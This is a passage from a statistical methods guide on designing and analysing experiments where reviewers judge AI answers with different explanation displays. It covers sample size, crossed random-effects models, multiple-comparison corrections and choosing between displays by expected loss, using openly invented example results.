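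To detect a saving of 0.06 reliably, the company would need about 370 reviewers and 920 answers, almost eight times as many of each. Around 310 of those answers would have to be faulty, so with a 10% fault rate its checkers would have to examine about 3,100 answers from the queue. The company might reasonably decide to look only for large savings, in which case it should say so in its plan.

### Why more reviewers can't replace outputs

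Doubling the number of reviewers halves the first and third terms of the formula, the third because more reviewers make more judgements. The second term, 2b/I, stays the same because it depends only on the number of answers. This table shows what happens to accuracy, the simplest outcome, under different plans.

| Reviewers | Answers | Judgements per arm | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
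|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 120 | 480 | 3.1 points | 8.6 points |
| 48 | 240 | 480 | 3.0 points | 8.3 points |
| 96 | 120 | 960 | 2.3 points | 6.4 points |
| 96 | 240 | 960 | 2.2 points | 6.1 points |
| 160 | 12 | 480 | 4.1 points | 11.6 points |
| 1,600 | 12 | 4,800 | 3.3 points | 9.2 points |

In the first four plans each reviewer judges 40 answers, and in the last two each judges all 12. With 1,600 reviewers and 12 answers, the company would collect ten times as many judgements as in its actual plan and still get a less precise result. With only 12 answers, no number of reviewers could bring the minimum detectable effect below 8.9 points or raise the chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points above about 35%. If the quotations happened to be unusually good for those 12 answers, the estimated gain would be too high however many reviewers took part, because they would all judge the same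 answers.

Brysbaert and Stevens draw on an analysis by Westfall, Kenny and Judd, which shows that when a study has too few participants or too few stimuli (the items participants respond to), the number needed of the other can become infinite. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* gives the example of research on the "risky shift", the idea that groups take more risks than individuals do. These studies relied almost entirely on one set of decision problems, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative. Researchers could have discovered this by repeating the experiments with new problems, but not with new people alone. The paper recommends that anyone repeating such a study use a new sample of stimuli, and often a larger one.

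A team could leave out the second term if it cared only about the particular outputs in the test, as it might with a fixed set of standard forms that reviewers will check repeatedly. But the company's reviewers will face new answers every day, so leaving out the term would make the results look more certain than they are. Judd and colleagues warn that ignoring variation between stimuli can produce a false-alarm rate far above the stated 5%.

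For the company's plan, though, adding reviewers would help more than adding answers. The residual makes up about 71% of the variance, and only additional judgements reduce it. The existing reviewers could also provide these by each judging more answers, until they tire. If the 48 reviewers each judged 80 of the 120 answers instead of 40, the minimum detectable effect would fall to 6.9 points.

The number of judgements needed depends on what the experiment measures and how small a difference it must detect. For reaction-time experiments looking for differences of about 15 milliseconds, Brysbaert and Stevens recommend at least 1,600 judgements per condition, for example from 40 people each judging 40 stimuli. An experiment that collects accept-or-reject verdicts needs its own calculation.

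### Estimating the variances from a pilot

The company can estimate the variances with a pilot in which several reviewers judge each answer and each reviewer judges several answers in every arm. It then fits a mixed model, a regression that estimates the average difference between arms and how much reviewers and answers vary around it.

Before entering the model's output into the formula, the company needs to check how the software codes the arms. If the two arms are coded as +½ and −½, the variance the model reports for reviewers' responses is the variance of the difference between arms, which is 2a, so the company has to halve it to get a. If the codes are +1 and −1, the reported variance is that of half the difference, a/2, so the company has to double it. Judd and colleagues warn that coding the arms as 0 and 1 also changes the meaning of the variance reported for reviewers' general skill.

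Small pilots give rough estimates, especially of a and b, so the company should try a range of values. If both were twice as large as assumed, the minimum detectable effect for accuracy would rise from 8.6 to 9.7 points. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports a similar check for a planned sample of 250 clinicians, using intraclass correlations between 0.1 and 0.4. (An intraclass correlation is the share of the total variation that comes from lasting differences between groups of observations, such as the judgements of different clinicians.) Across this range, the study had more than an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.8, equivalent to raising a 50% success rate to 64%.

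A pilot is a poor guide to the size of the effect. If its standard error is 10 points, it could easily show a gain of 12 points when the true gain is 2. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) used the variances from a pilot with 57 people but replaced the pilot's effects with target values. The researchers then simulated experiments with 100 to 500 participants and chose 300, which gave more than an 80% chance of detecting the targets. The targets were large, and 300 people might not have been enough to detect smaller ones. One target, 0.8 on the log-odds scale, would raise a 30% chance of changing one's mind to 49%.

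### Checking the plan by simulation

The formula assumes a balanced design, while a real experiment will have missing judgements and perhaps some carryover. A simulation can include both. It also lets the company test the analysis it actually plans to use. The steps are:

1. Create 48 imaginary reviewers and 120 imaginary answers, with skills, levels of difficulty and responses to the displays drawn at random using the pilot's variances.
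2. Assign the answers to reviewers by the planned rotation.
3. Calculate the chance that each reviewer accepts each answer, including the smallest effect worth detecting, and draw a verdict at random.
4. Analyse the verdicts exactly as planned and record whether the analysis detects the effect.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times with new reviewers and answers.

The share of runs that detect the effect is the experiment's power. If the true power is 80%, an estimate from 1,000 runs has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The company should also run the simulation with no effect. If the analysis then finds a significant difference in much more than 5% of runs, it produces too many false alarms.

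Before relying on the simulation, the company can check that fitting a model to the simulated data recovers the values used to generate it. The online tutorial *Simulate data with crossed random factors* demonstrates this with an imaginary experiment on how fast people classify facial expressions. It generates response times from known variances, fits a model to them and compares the model's estimates with the original values. A mismatch in a single run may be due to chance, but one that persists across runs suggests a mistake in the code.

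A simulation gives the number of usable participants a study needs, but a team may have to recruit many more. For *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), a simulation showed that 340 people, 85 in each of four arms, would give 82% power. The researchers had to recruit 551 because they excluded so many, particularly from the arm without AI support. They assigned the first 400 at random and the rest to whichever arms were short of people. This filled every arm, but it weakened the randomisation and couldn't undo any bias from the uneven exclusions.

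### The 2026 guidelines for randomised trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes 33 guidelines for experiments that measure how AI affects people's performance. One is that researchers should state their primary outcome, minimum detectable effect and threshold for practical importance before they start. The company can follow this advice by stating that the smallest saving it can detect is 0.17 per answer and the smallest it considers worthwhile is 0.06.

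The advice on effect sizes suits explanation experiments less well. Where a field has no benchmarks, the guidelines recommend planning for a d of 0.3 to 0.4, which they call conservative. Brysbaert and Stevens suggest the same range for psychology in general. But Haag's average for explanations is 0.09, so an experiment planned for 0.3 would probably fail to detect the benefit of an average explanation. The guidelines also recommend judging effects by their costs and their importance in the field instead of by Cohen's conventions, which is a better approach.

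According to the guidelines, testing an interaction, such as whether critiques help new reviewers more than experienced ones, takes about four times as large a sample as testing a main effect. Splitting the reviewers into two equal groups roughly doubles the variance of each group's estimated effect, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles it again. The fourfold figure assumes the interaction is as large as the main effect. If it is half as large, the experiment needs about 16 times the sample.

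The most demanding recommendation is to require a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about AI's effects. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group. Suppose researchers test 100 displays, of which ten help, and each experiment has 80% power. At 0.05, they would expect to detect eight of the helpful displays and get 4.5 false positives, so more than a third of their significant results would be false. At 0.005, with experiments enlarged to keep 80% power, they would expect 0.45 false positives, or about one in 19 significant results.

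Keeping 80% power at the stricter threshold takes about 70% more data. Without the extra data, the company's minimum detectable effect for accuracy would rise from 8.6 to 11.1 points, and its chance of detecting a true gain of 8.6 points would fall from 80% to 50%. According to the paper, nobody has yet checked whether following the guidelines improves research.

The right significance threshold depends on the consequences of a mistake. If the company adopts a display that doesn't help, it wastes some reading time and can reverse the decision later. If it misses a display that saves $0.24 per answer, it loses $240 a day on 1,000 answers. The company can therefore reasonably use a threshold of 0.05, corrected for its three comparisons. A researcher who wants to claim that critiques help reviewers in general has a stronger reason to use 0.005, because other organisations may act on the claim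 without testing it themselves. The company's experiment could support such a general claim only if the effect were large. At the 0.005 threshold, it would have about an 88% chance of detecting a saving as large as the $0.237 per answer from quoted sources, but only about a 4% chance of detecting a saving of $0.06.

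## Analysing the judgements

The standard test for comparing two percentages treats every verdict as an independent observation. If the company used it to compare the share of right verdicts in two arms of the between-reviewer version of its experiment, with 12 reviewers per arm, it would find a significant difference between two equally good displays about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

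### How much 480 judgements are worth

Suppose reviewers are right 70% of the time with either display. The variance of one verdict is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. If the 480 verdicts in each arm were independent, the standard error of the difference between the arms would be:

√(2 × 0.21 ÷ 480) = 0.030, or 3.0 percentage points

But each reviewer gives 40 of those verdicts, so they aren't independent. In the sample-size calculation, lasting differences between reviewers had a variance of 0.010 for skill and 0.004 for their response to a display. Together these make up 0.014 ÷ 0.21 = 6.7% of the total variance, which is the intraclass correlation. The design effect is the factor by which it inflates the variance of the comparison:

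design effect = 1 + (verdicts per reviewer − 1) × intraclass correlation = 1 + 39 × 0.067 = 3.6

The 480 verdicts therefore carry about as much information as 480 ÷ 3.6 = 133 independent ones. The true standard error is 5.6 points, which is √3.6 = 1.9 times as large as the one calculated by treating all the verdicts as independent.

The test counts a difference as significant if it exceeds 1.96 times the standard error the test calculates, or about 5.8 points. That is only 1.04 times the true standard error, so chance alone produces a difference at least that large 30% of the time. Collecting more verdicts from the same reviewers raises this false-alarm rate, which would be about 43% with 80 verdicts per reviewer.

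In the company's actual design, where differences in skill cancel out, the same test would give false alarms only about 6% of the time. But shared answers can cause the same error. In the plan with 1,600 reviewers and 12 answers, the test would use a standard error of 0.9 points instead of the true 3.3, and its false-alarm rate would be about 58%. Allowing only for differences between reviewers would hardly lower that rate.

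The commentary *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* criticises a published study that compared eleven radiologists with commercial AI software. The radiologists read many of the same 50 cases, producing more than 16,000 findings. These findings were not independent, but the researchers used a test that assumes they were. The commentary concludes that the researchers probably overstated the significance of their results.

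A study of explanations has a similar weakness. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), six ophthalmologists looked for early diabetic eye disease in 60 images per condition. They were right 61.1% of the time without AI, 75.8% with the AI's prediction and 78.6% when boxes also marked the suspicious regions. The analysis did not model differences between the ophthalmologists. The reported 95% interval for the prediction alone, 71.1% to 80.0%, is what 360 independent verdicts would give. With the intraclass correlation assumed for the company, the interval would be about 66% to 86%. The differences between conditions are less affected because the same six people worked in all three.

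### A model with reviewers and answers

*Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) recommends a mixed model with crossed random effects as the best way to control false positives in such experiments. "Crossed" means that each reviewer judges many answers and many reviewers judge each answer. The company can use a logistic version, which suits outcomes with two values. Here the outcome is whether the reviewer rejects the answer:

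log-odds of rejection = baseline + arm + fault + arm × fault + period + period × fault + reviewer terms + answer terms

If P is the chance of a rejection, its log-odds are ln[P ÷ (1 − P)]. A chance of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 73% has log-odds of 1.

| Term | What it represents |
|---|---|
| Baseline | How readily reviewers reject correct answers in the control |
| Arm | How much a display changes the rejection of correct answers |
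| Fault | How much more readily reviewers reject faulty answers than correct ones in the control |
| Arm × fault | How much more a display changes the rejection of faulty answers than of correct ones |
| Period | Practice or fatigue across the four blocks |
| Period × fault | Any change across the blocks in reviewers' ability to tell faulty answers from correct ones |
| Reviewer terms | Each reviewer's readiness to reject, ability to spot faults and personal response to each display |
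| Answer terms | How suspicious each answer looks, and how each display changes that |

Without the reviewer and answer terms, the baseline for the invented results is −1.90, the log-odds of the control reviewers' 13% rejection rate for correct answers. They reject 36% of faulty answers, which gives a fault term of 1.33, the difference in log-odds. The critique raises the rejection rate for correct answers to 16%, which gives an arm term of 0.24. It raises the rate for faulty answers to 63%, an increase of 1.11 in log-odds. Subtracting the arm term leaves an arm × fault term of 0.86 (calculated before rounding). For quoted sources, the arm term is −0.30 and the arm × fault term is 1.15. This matches the signal detection results, where quoted sources had the higher d′ and the critique had the lower c.

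*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) used models of this kind, with random effects for participants and for the items they judged. Its test of the effect of comment quality adjusted for whether each item was correct. This adjustment accounts for correct and incorrect items differing in how hard they are to judge. To show whether an explanation helps reviewers judge one kind but hinders them on the other, the model must also include the arm × fault term.

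The terms for how each reviewer responds to a display are easy to forget. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power* found that leaving such variation out of the model can raise the false-alarm rate to 20–50%, depending on how much the effect varies and how many observations each group contributes. With the variances assumed for the company, the rate would be about 9% if the variation were left out for both reviewers and answers.

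*Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* (Barr, 2013) discusses which random effects a model needs to test an interaction. Under a common guideline, reviewers need a random effect for arm × fault, because each reviewer sees both faulty and correct answers in every arm. Answers need only a random effect for arm, because each answer is either faulty in every arm or correct in every arm.

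### From log-odds to percentage points

The same change in log-odds can mean very different changes in percentage points. An increase of 1.11 raises a 36% chance of rejection to 63%, a gain of 27 points, but a 5% chance to only 14%, a gain of 9. Reporting the odds ratio alone (e^1.11, or about 3) would hide this difference.

To get percentage points, the company uses the fitted model to predict how often reviewers would reject each test answer with each display, then averages the predictions. The average must also account for variation among reviewers and answers. For example, a log-odds of 1 is a 73% chance for a typical reviewer and answer, but if the reviewer and answer terms together have a standard deviation of 1.2, the average chance across all reviewers and answers is about 69%.

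The averages give overreliance and underreliance for each arm, and the cost formula turns them into a cost per answer. To get a 95% confidence interval, the company can repeat the calculation 1,000 times with model coefficients drawn at random from their estimated range of uncertainty. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting differences in cost.

### When the model will not fit

The full model is too complex for the company's data. It has eight terms for each reviewer, one for each combination of display and kind of answer, and four terms for each answer. The software has to estimate a variance for every term and a correlation for every pair within each of these two sets. That makes 46 quantities, but each reviewer sees only three or four faulty answers with each display.

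The software may then fail to converge, meaning it can't find a stable solution. Or it may return a singular fit, for example with a variance of exactly zero or a correlation of exactly 1. A singular fit is not always alarming. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, the main model gave a singular fit for differences between topics, but it still showed that items (standard deviation 0.85) varied much more than participants (0.29).

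The company can avoid most of these problems by planning a simpler model. If it assumes that responses vary by the same amount for every display and ignores the correlations, only six variances remain. Four describe how reviewers differ in their readiness to reject, ability to spot faults, response to a display, and response to a display on faulty answers. The other two describe how answers differ in how suspicious they look and how much a display changes reviewers' judgements of them.

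If that model also fails, the company should check the data for coding errors, try another fitting algorithm and then remove terms in an order it has written down in advance. For example, *ManyBabies 3*, a study of infants in many laboratories, planned to remove variation in the interactions first, then variation in how laboratories and participants responded, and finally the general differences between laboratories and between participants. *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* (2017) advises against ignoring the software's warnings or removing terms at random until they stop. The paper also questions the common assumption that a failure to converge means the model has the wrong random effects.

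Statisticians disagree about whether to remove terms from a model that does fit. *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues, 2015) reports simulated experiments with 50 participants and 20 items in which the treatment affected everyone equally. The full model detected a real effect in 36.4% of experiments, compared with 45.5% for a model without the unnecessary terms. The paper recommends removing terms that the data don't support, but with a lenient test that keeps any term with a p-value below 0.2. However, a small experiment may not detect real variation, and the researcher may then remove a term that was preventing false alarms.

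For a decision with one planned analysis, the company should keep the responses to displays in the model unless it can't be fitted with them. A slight loss of power is better than an argument over whether the company chose the model that favoured a display. Another option is a Bayesian model, which combines the data with initial assumptions about plausible variances. Matuschek and colleagues note that full models usually converge when they are Bayesian, but doubt that fitting an overcomplicated model makes sense even then.

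### Simpler analyses and small groups of reviewers

The company can check the mixed model against a much simpler analysis. It calculates each reviewer's accuracy in two arms, subtracts one from the other and runs a paired t-test on the 48 differences. With the assumed variances, the standard error is 3.1 points, the same as in the sample-size calculation. In a between-reviewer design, the company would compare 12 reviewers' averages with those of 12 others, again treating each reviewer as one observation.

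This works well for the company because its reviewers judge many different answers between them. With only 12 answers, it would fail as badly as a test that assumed independence. Some researchers run one test on participants' averages and another on items' averages, but *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that this doesn't keep false alarms at the intended rate either.

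The company could instead fit an ordinary regression with clustered standard errors, which allow verdicts by the same reviewer to be correlated. Two-way clustering also allows verdicts on the same answer to be correlated. Clustering needs no assumptions about how reviewers' responses are distributed, but it does need many clusters. The company's 48 reviewers and 120 answers are probably enough. With six or eight reviewers, the standard errors tend to be too small, and the company would need a correction for small samples.

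A permutation test uses the experiment's random assignment. If the displays make no difference, every reviewer would have given the same verdicts under a different assignment. The company can therefore repeat the assignment thousands of times on a computer, calculate the difference between arms each time, and count how often it is at least as large as the observed difference.

The test must repeat the assignment procedure the experiment used. If the company numbers its answer sets the same way in all four orders, reviewers in the same position in each order judge the same answers in the same blocks. This gives 12 groups of four reviewers, and the test shuffles the four orders within each group. Shuffling individual verdicts instead would repeat the original error of treating them as independent.

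| Analysis | Differences it allows for | Use with few reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed model | Between reviewers and between answers | Estimates variation between reviewers poorly |
| t-test on reviewer averages | Between reviewers | Sound if the averages are roughly normal, but detects only large effects |
| Clustered standard errors | Between reviewers, and between answers in the two-way version | Too many false alarms without a correction |
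| Permutation test | Between the actual reviewers and answers | Best choice, if enough assignments were possible |

With very few reviewers, even a permutation test may be unable to reach significance. Six people can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2 ÷ 20 = 10%. With four people per group, it is 2.9%. *Power of a randomization test* found a similar limit in simulations of designs where each participant moves from a baseline phase to a treatment phase. The false-alarm rate was 1% instead of 5% with two participants, which also means low power, and it reached 5% with six.

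A permutation test supports only the conclusion that the displays made a difference to these reviewers on these answers. Kraft and colleagues used such tests with their eight sleep scorers, where a general claim about the profession would have been hard to defend. The company wants to know about future answers, so it should use the mixed model for its main analysis and the permutation test as a check.

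### Methods from radiology

Radiologists have long faced the same problem, since their experiments usually have several readers interpret the same scans. They call this a multi-reader, multi-case study. They usually measure the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

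An AUROC belongs to a whole set of cases, so researchers can't enter it into a model case by case. The Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz method solves this with the jackknife, which removes one case at a time:

pseudo-value of a case = n × (AUROC with all n cases) − (n − 1) × (AUROC without that case)

Suppose a reader's AUROC is 0.800 on 100 cases and 0.799 when one case is left out. That case has a pseudo-value of 100 × 0.800 − 99 × 0.799 = 0.899, which is above the average because the reader ranked the case well. An analysis of variance then treats the pseudo-values like ordinary scores, and treats both readers and cases as random samples. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* used this method to compare readings with and without AI. The related Obuchowski–Rockette method analyses the readers' AUROCs directly and allows for correlations that arise because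 the readers read the same cases.

*Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, a recent example, had readers give each case a suspicion score and decide whether to recall the patient. The researchers compared AUROCs with the Obuchowski–Rockette method and used mixed models for accuracy and the other decision-based measures. AI assistance modestly improved AUROC and shortened reading times, but didn't significantly change accuracy. These results are compatible because readers can rank cases better without changing many of their decisions. A gain in AUROC is therefore no substitute for a gain in accuracy when a team needs better decisions.

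An analysis can treat readers as a random sample even when they weren't recruited as one. *An Assessment of Deep Learning's Impact on General Dentists' Ability* analysed its ten dentists this way and took statistical significance to suggest that the findings apply to the wider population of readers and cases. But the researchers had approached 17 dentists who were available at one university, and seven did not take part. The analysis accounts for chance in which dentists were chosen, but it doesn't account for the possibility that those who agreed to take part were keener on AI.

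The mixed model suits the company better than these methods. A separate AUROC for each reviewer and display would be calculated from three or four faulty answers, and the company's main outcome depends on verdicts rather than rankings.

### Missing verdicts and unopened explanations

If a reviewer leaves after two blocks, the mixed model can still use their first 20 verdicts. The results remain unbiased if the recorded data explain who leaves, for example if reviewers who did badly in the first block are more likely to go. They can be biased if reviewers leave or skip answers for reasons the model doesn't include.

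Skipped answers can make an explanation look more helpful than it is. Suppose reviewers in the critique arm would have accepted 59 of the 160 faulty answers (37%), but they skip 16 of those 59 because the critique confuses them. They then accept 43 of the remaining 144, so measured overreliance falls by 7 points to 30% only because confused reviewers skipped answers they would have accepted.

The company can prevent this by requiring a verdict on every answer. If its live system allows skipping, it should score a skip by what happens next, for instance as a rejection if skipped answers go to an employee. Otherwise, it can calculate the two extremes, which are 37% if all 16 skipped answers count as accepted and 27% if they all count as rejected.

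Participants who leave background questions unanswered need not be excluded from the analysis. Recchia and colleagues' planned model left out nine participants who hadn't answered questions about their experience or English. The researchers then repeated the analysis without using those answers, so they could include all 106 participants, and found the same pattern.

The main analysis should keep every verdict in its assigned arm, even if the reviewer ignored the explanation. Suppose the quoted sources appeared only after a click, and reviewers opened them for 60% of faulty answers. They caught 75% of the faults when they opened the sources and 30% when they didn't, or 57% overall. The 39-point gap between that 75% and the control arm's 36% may not be due only to reading the sources, because reviewers who click may be more careful, or may click when they are already suspicious.

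The fair comparison is between 57% when sources were offered and 36% when they weren't, a gain of 21 points from offering them. Reviewers opened the sources for 60% of the answers, so if unopened sources have no effect, the gain on those answers is 21 ÷ 0.6 = 35 points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends comparing the assigned arms as the primary analysis and estimating the effect on those who used the treatment as a further check. The company needs the 21-point figure because it can offer sources but can't make reviewers read them.

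### Carryover and subgroups

To check for carryover, the company can add a term to the model for the display in the previous block. The four balanced orders make this possible, but the estimate will be rough. For example, the company could compare control verdicts from the 24 reviewers who had already seen the critique with those from the 24 who had not, but the standard error for accuracy would be about 5 points. The first group also saw the control one block later on average, so the comparison has to allow for practice. The company should report the estimate with its interval.

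Claims about subgroups need a direct comparison between the subgroups. Djoumessi and colleagues conclude that explanations were most effective for difficult decisions. For images with mild disease, accuracy was 48.3% without AI, 61.7% with the prediction and 73.3% with the explanation added. Only the last figure was significantly higher than accuracy without AI. The effect of adding the explanation, an increase from 61.7% to 73.3%, was not significant (p = 0.13).

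To show that explanations help more with difficult images, the study would have to compare that gain of 11.6 points with the change for other images. Accuracy on healthy ones was 2.5 points lower with explanations than with the prediction alone. The two effects differ by about 14 points, with a standard error of about 8 points even if all the verdicts were independent. The idea is plausible, but a study with six ophthalmologists and 20 images of each kind is too small to establish it.

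Subgroups of outputs can be even smaller. Kim and colleagues noticed that some of their model's explanations contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Contradictions appeared in 3 of the 12 explanations for incorrect answers and none of the 12 for correct ones. The researchers had not assigned the contradictions at random, so any effect on reliance could also come from other features of those three questions.

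Testing many subgroups also produces false positives. With ten independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is 40%. The company should name one or two subgroups in advance, such as obvious and plausible faults, test whether the difference between arms depends on the subgroup, and label all other subgroup analyses exploratory.

### What to preregister and report

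A preregistration is a dated, public plan that researchers file before they collect data. The company might keep its plan private, but it should still date it and store it where nobody can alter it. The plan should contain:

- the primary outcome, including the fault rate and costs, and the smallest worthwhile saving
- the program that assigns reviewers, orders and answers, with the random seed that reproduces its choices
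- rules for excluding people and for handling skipped answers, interruptions and software failures
- the model, the order in which to simplify it and the method for calculating costs and intervals
- the correction for three comparisons with the control
- the subgroups, the carryover checks and the simpler analyses that will accompany the main one

Kim and colleagues show how to report exclusions. They set three criteria in advance and removed 12 responses (3.75%). Three took under five minutes, nine came from participants who failed an attention check after the task, and one was off topic. These counts add up to 13 because one response met two criteria.

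The company's report should give the same detail for each order and display, from the number of reviewers assigned to the number of verdicts analysed. It should also include:

- the number of faulty and correct answers that reviewers accepted and rejected in each arm
- the differences in percentage points and cost, with confidence intervals
- the estimated variation between reviewers and between answers, which other teams need to plan their own studies
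- every departure from the plan, with the reason and the result of the original analysis
- the instructions, stored answers, explanations, analysis code and software versions

Other teams also need the individual verdicts. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of lung-scan studies, could not properly account for shared readers and cases because none of the studies reported results for each reader and case. The paper warns that its intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

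Access to the data matters even when a study describes its methods. The guidelines for AI trials cite a large project in which independent researchers reanalysed social and behavioural studies, making their own justifiable choices about the analysis. They reached the same qualitative conclusion as the original study 74% of the time, but their estimates closely matched the original ones only 34% of the time.

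The company's data file needs one row per verdict, 1,920 in all. Each row should give codes for the reviewer and the answer, along with the display, the block, the position within the block, whether the answer was faulty, the verdict and the review time. Skipped answers should have rows too. Because the reviewers are employees, the company should replace their names with random codes and keep the key away from their managers. With only 48 people, details such as age or years of service could still identify someone, so the shared file should leave them out or give them only in broad groups.

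## Choosing between the variants

The analysis gives the company an estimated gain and a standard error for each display. The company still has to work out whether a display beats the bare answer, whether one display is better than another, and which one to adopt now. A display may be the sensible one to adopt even if nobody has shown that it is better than its closest rival.

Accuracy is the simplest outcome for showing how the methods work. In the invented results, accuracy exceeded the control's by 2 points with the rationale, 9 with quoted sources and 7 with the critique. Each gain has a standard error of 3.1 points, as does the difference between any two displays. Dividing each gain by its standard error, before rounding, gives ratios of 0.65, 2.95 and 2.29.

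### Testing the differences

| Question | Method | Difference needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a display beat the control? | Dunnett's test | 7.2 points | Quoted sources do |
| Do any two arms differ? | Tukey's test | 7.8 points | Quoted sources and the control do |
| Which arms could still be the best? | Hsu's method | 6.3 points behind the leader rules an arm out | Quoted sources and the critique |

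A single planned comparison is significant at the 5% level if its ratio exceeds 1.96. With three displays, at least one would pass that threshold about one time in eight even if none of them made any difference. Dunnett's test brings the chance of such a false alarm back to 5% by raising the threshold to 2.35. It also allows for the shared control, which makes all three displays look good if it happens to do badly. Only quoted sources pass the higher threshold, and the critique falls short by about 0.2 points.

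Tukey's test covers all six pairs of arms, so its threshold is higher, at 2.57. Holm's method, which also works for all pairs, ranks the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 6, the next with 0.05 ÷ 5 and so on, stopping at the first one above its threshold. The difference between quoted sources and the control is significant (p = 0.003), but the next smallest p-value, 0.022, is above its threshold of 0.01. The 7.2-point result that Spitzer and colleagues reported for radiologists (P = 0.040) would also not be significant under Holm's correction over all six pairs.

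If the company applied Holm's method only to the three comparisons with the control, the critique would pass, because its p-value of 0.022 is below the second threshold of 0.025. A company that picked its method after seeing the results could therefore choose whether the critique passed. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, explain why Spotify uses the simpler Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Holm's method generally detects more real effects, but its confidence intervals are harder to explain and sometimes have no finite limit.

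Hsu's method compares each arm with the best of the others. It rules out the control, which is 9 points behind quoted sources, and the rationale, which is 7 points behind. The critique is only 2 points behind, so it could still be the best.

### Adopting a display without proof

The company has to choose a display for its reviewers, even though no test has shown whether quoted sources or the critique works better. It can compare the expected loss of each choice, which is the average amount it would lose by choosing that display, counting zero when the choice is right.

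Start with a flat prior, which treats every possible difference as equally plausible before the experiment. After the experiment, the true difference then follows a normal curve centred on 2 points with a standard deviation of 3.1. The chance that quoted sources are better than the critique is about 74%. For the display that is ahead:

expected loss = s × [φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z))]

Here s is the standard error, z is the lead divided by s, φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z. The expected loss is about 0.5 points for choosing quoted sources and about 2.5 points for choosing the critique, so on accuracy the company should choose quoted sources.

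In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, Manski (2026) argues that significance tests are a poor way to choose between options. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of adopting a useless treatment but a 10% to 20% chance of missing a useful one, and the theory behind the tests doesn't justify the difference. The tests also don't account for the size of the loss from each mistake. Manski prefers to judge a decision rule by its regret, which is the chance of a wrong choice multiplied by the resulting loss. In common settings, choosing the treatment with the highest average result keeps the largest possible regret close to the lowest achievable.

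His example is an early trial of the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir for severe COVID-19. Of the 99 patients assigned to the drugs, 19 died within 28 days, compared with 25 of the 100 who received standard care. Because the differences were not statistically significant, the researchers concluded they had observed no benefit. *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs* (2020) calculates what would happen if the true death rates were 20% with a new treatment and 25% without it. Doctors who chose the treatment with the better average outcome would pick the right one after 78.8% of trials, while those who waited for a significant result would pick it after 13.2%.

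The contrast is similar for the company, whose standard error for a difference in cost is 5.9 cents per answer. If it tested one display against the control and adopted whichever cost less, its average loss over many such experiments would be at most 1 cent per answer, whatever the true difference. If it switched only after a significant saving, the average loss could reach 6 cents, because it would often miss a worthwhile display.

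Manski concedes that the burden of proof might reasonably fall on a new treatment when the existing one is known to work well. It is hard to argue that the bare answer works well, since reviewers who see it accept 64% of the faults. The stronger reason for caution is that an explanation takes time to read and money to produce, and the company can include both in the comparison.

### When two displays cost about the same

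Quoted sources and the critique both beat the control on the primary outcome, cost per answer, by about four standard errors. The critique was 0.6 cents cheaper than quoted sources, but the chance that it is truly cheaper is only 54%, so there is almost no reason to choose one over the other on cost.

The choice between variants can depend on other costs. Suppose reviewers' time costs one cent a second, and they need five extra seconds for the rationale, six for quoted sources and nine for the critique. Suppose also that producing a rationale or finding a quotation costs one cent, and producing a critique costs two.

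| Display | Mistakes | Extra review time | Production | Total per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | $0.757 | – | – | $0.757 |
| Step-by-step rationale | $0.763 | $0.050 | $0.010 | $0.823 |
| Quoted sources | $0.520 | $0.060 | $0.010 | $0.590 |
| Critique | $0.514 | $0.090 | $0.020 | $0.624 |

Quoted sources now cost an estimated 3.4 cents less per answer than the critique. If the company knew the review times exactly, there would be about a 72% chance that the sources were cheaper, and the expected loss from choosing them would be about 1 cent per answer. In practice the company estimates the times too, so it should calculate intervals for the total cost.

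A practical limit, such as staff time, can settle the choice without these calculations. The critique would create more rewriting than employees can handle, so the company can't adopt it unless it hires someone.

### Showing that two displays are equally good

A difference that is not statistically significant may still be large. In the COVID-19 trial, the 95% interval for the change in the death rate ran from 17.3 points lower to 5.7 points higher. Manski calls it an elementary mistake to treat such an interval as evidence of no effect, because zero has no special status among the values inside it. Likewise, the company's interval runs from quoted sources being 4 points worse than the critique to 8 points better.

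To show that two displays are equivalent, the company must first set a margin, the largest difference it is willing to ignore. It then runs two one-sided tests, one to show that the difference is greater than minus the margin and one to show that it is less than plus the margin. Both tests succeed at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between those two limits.

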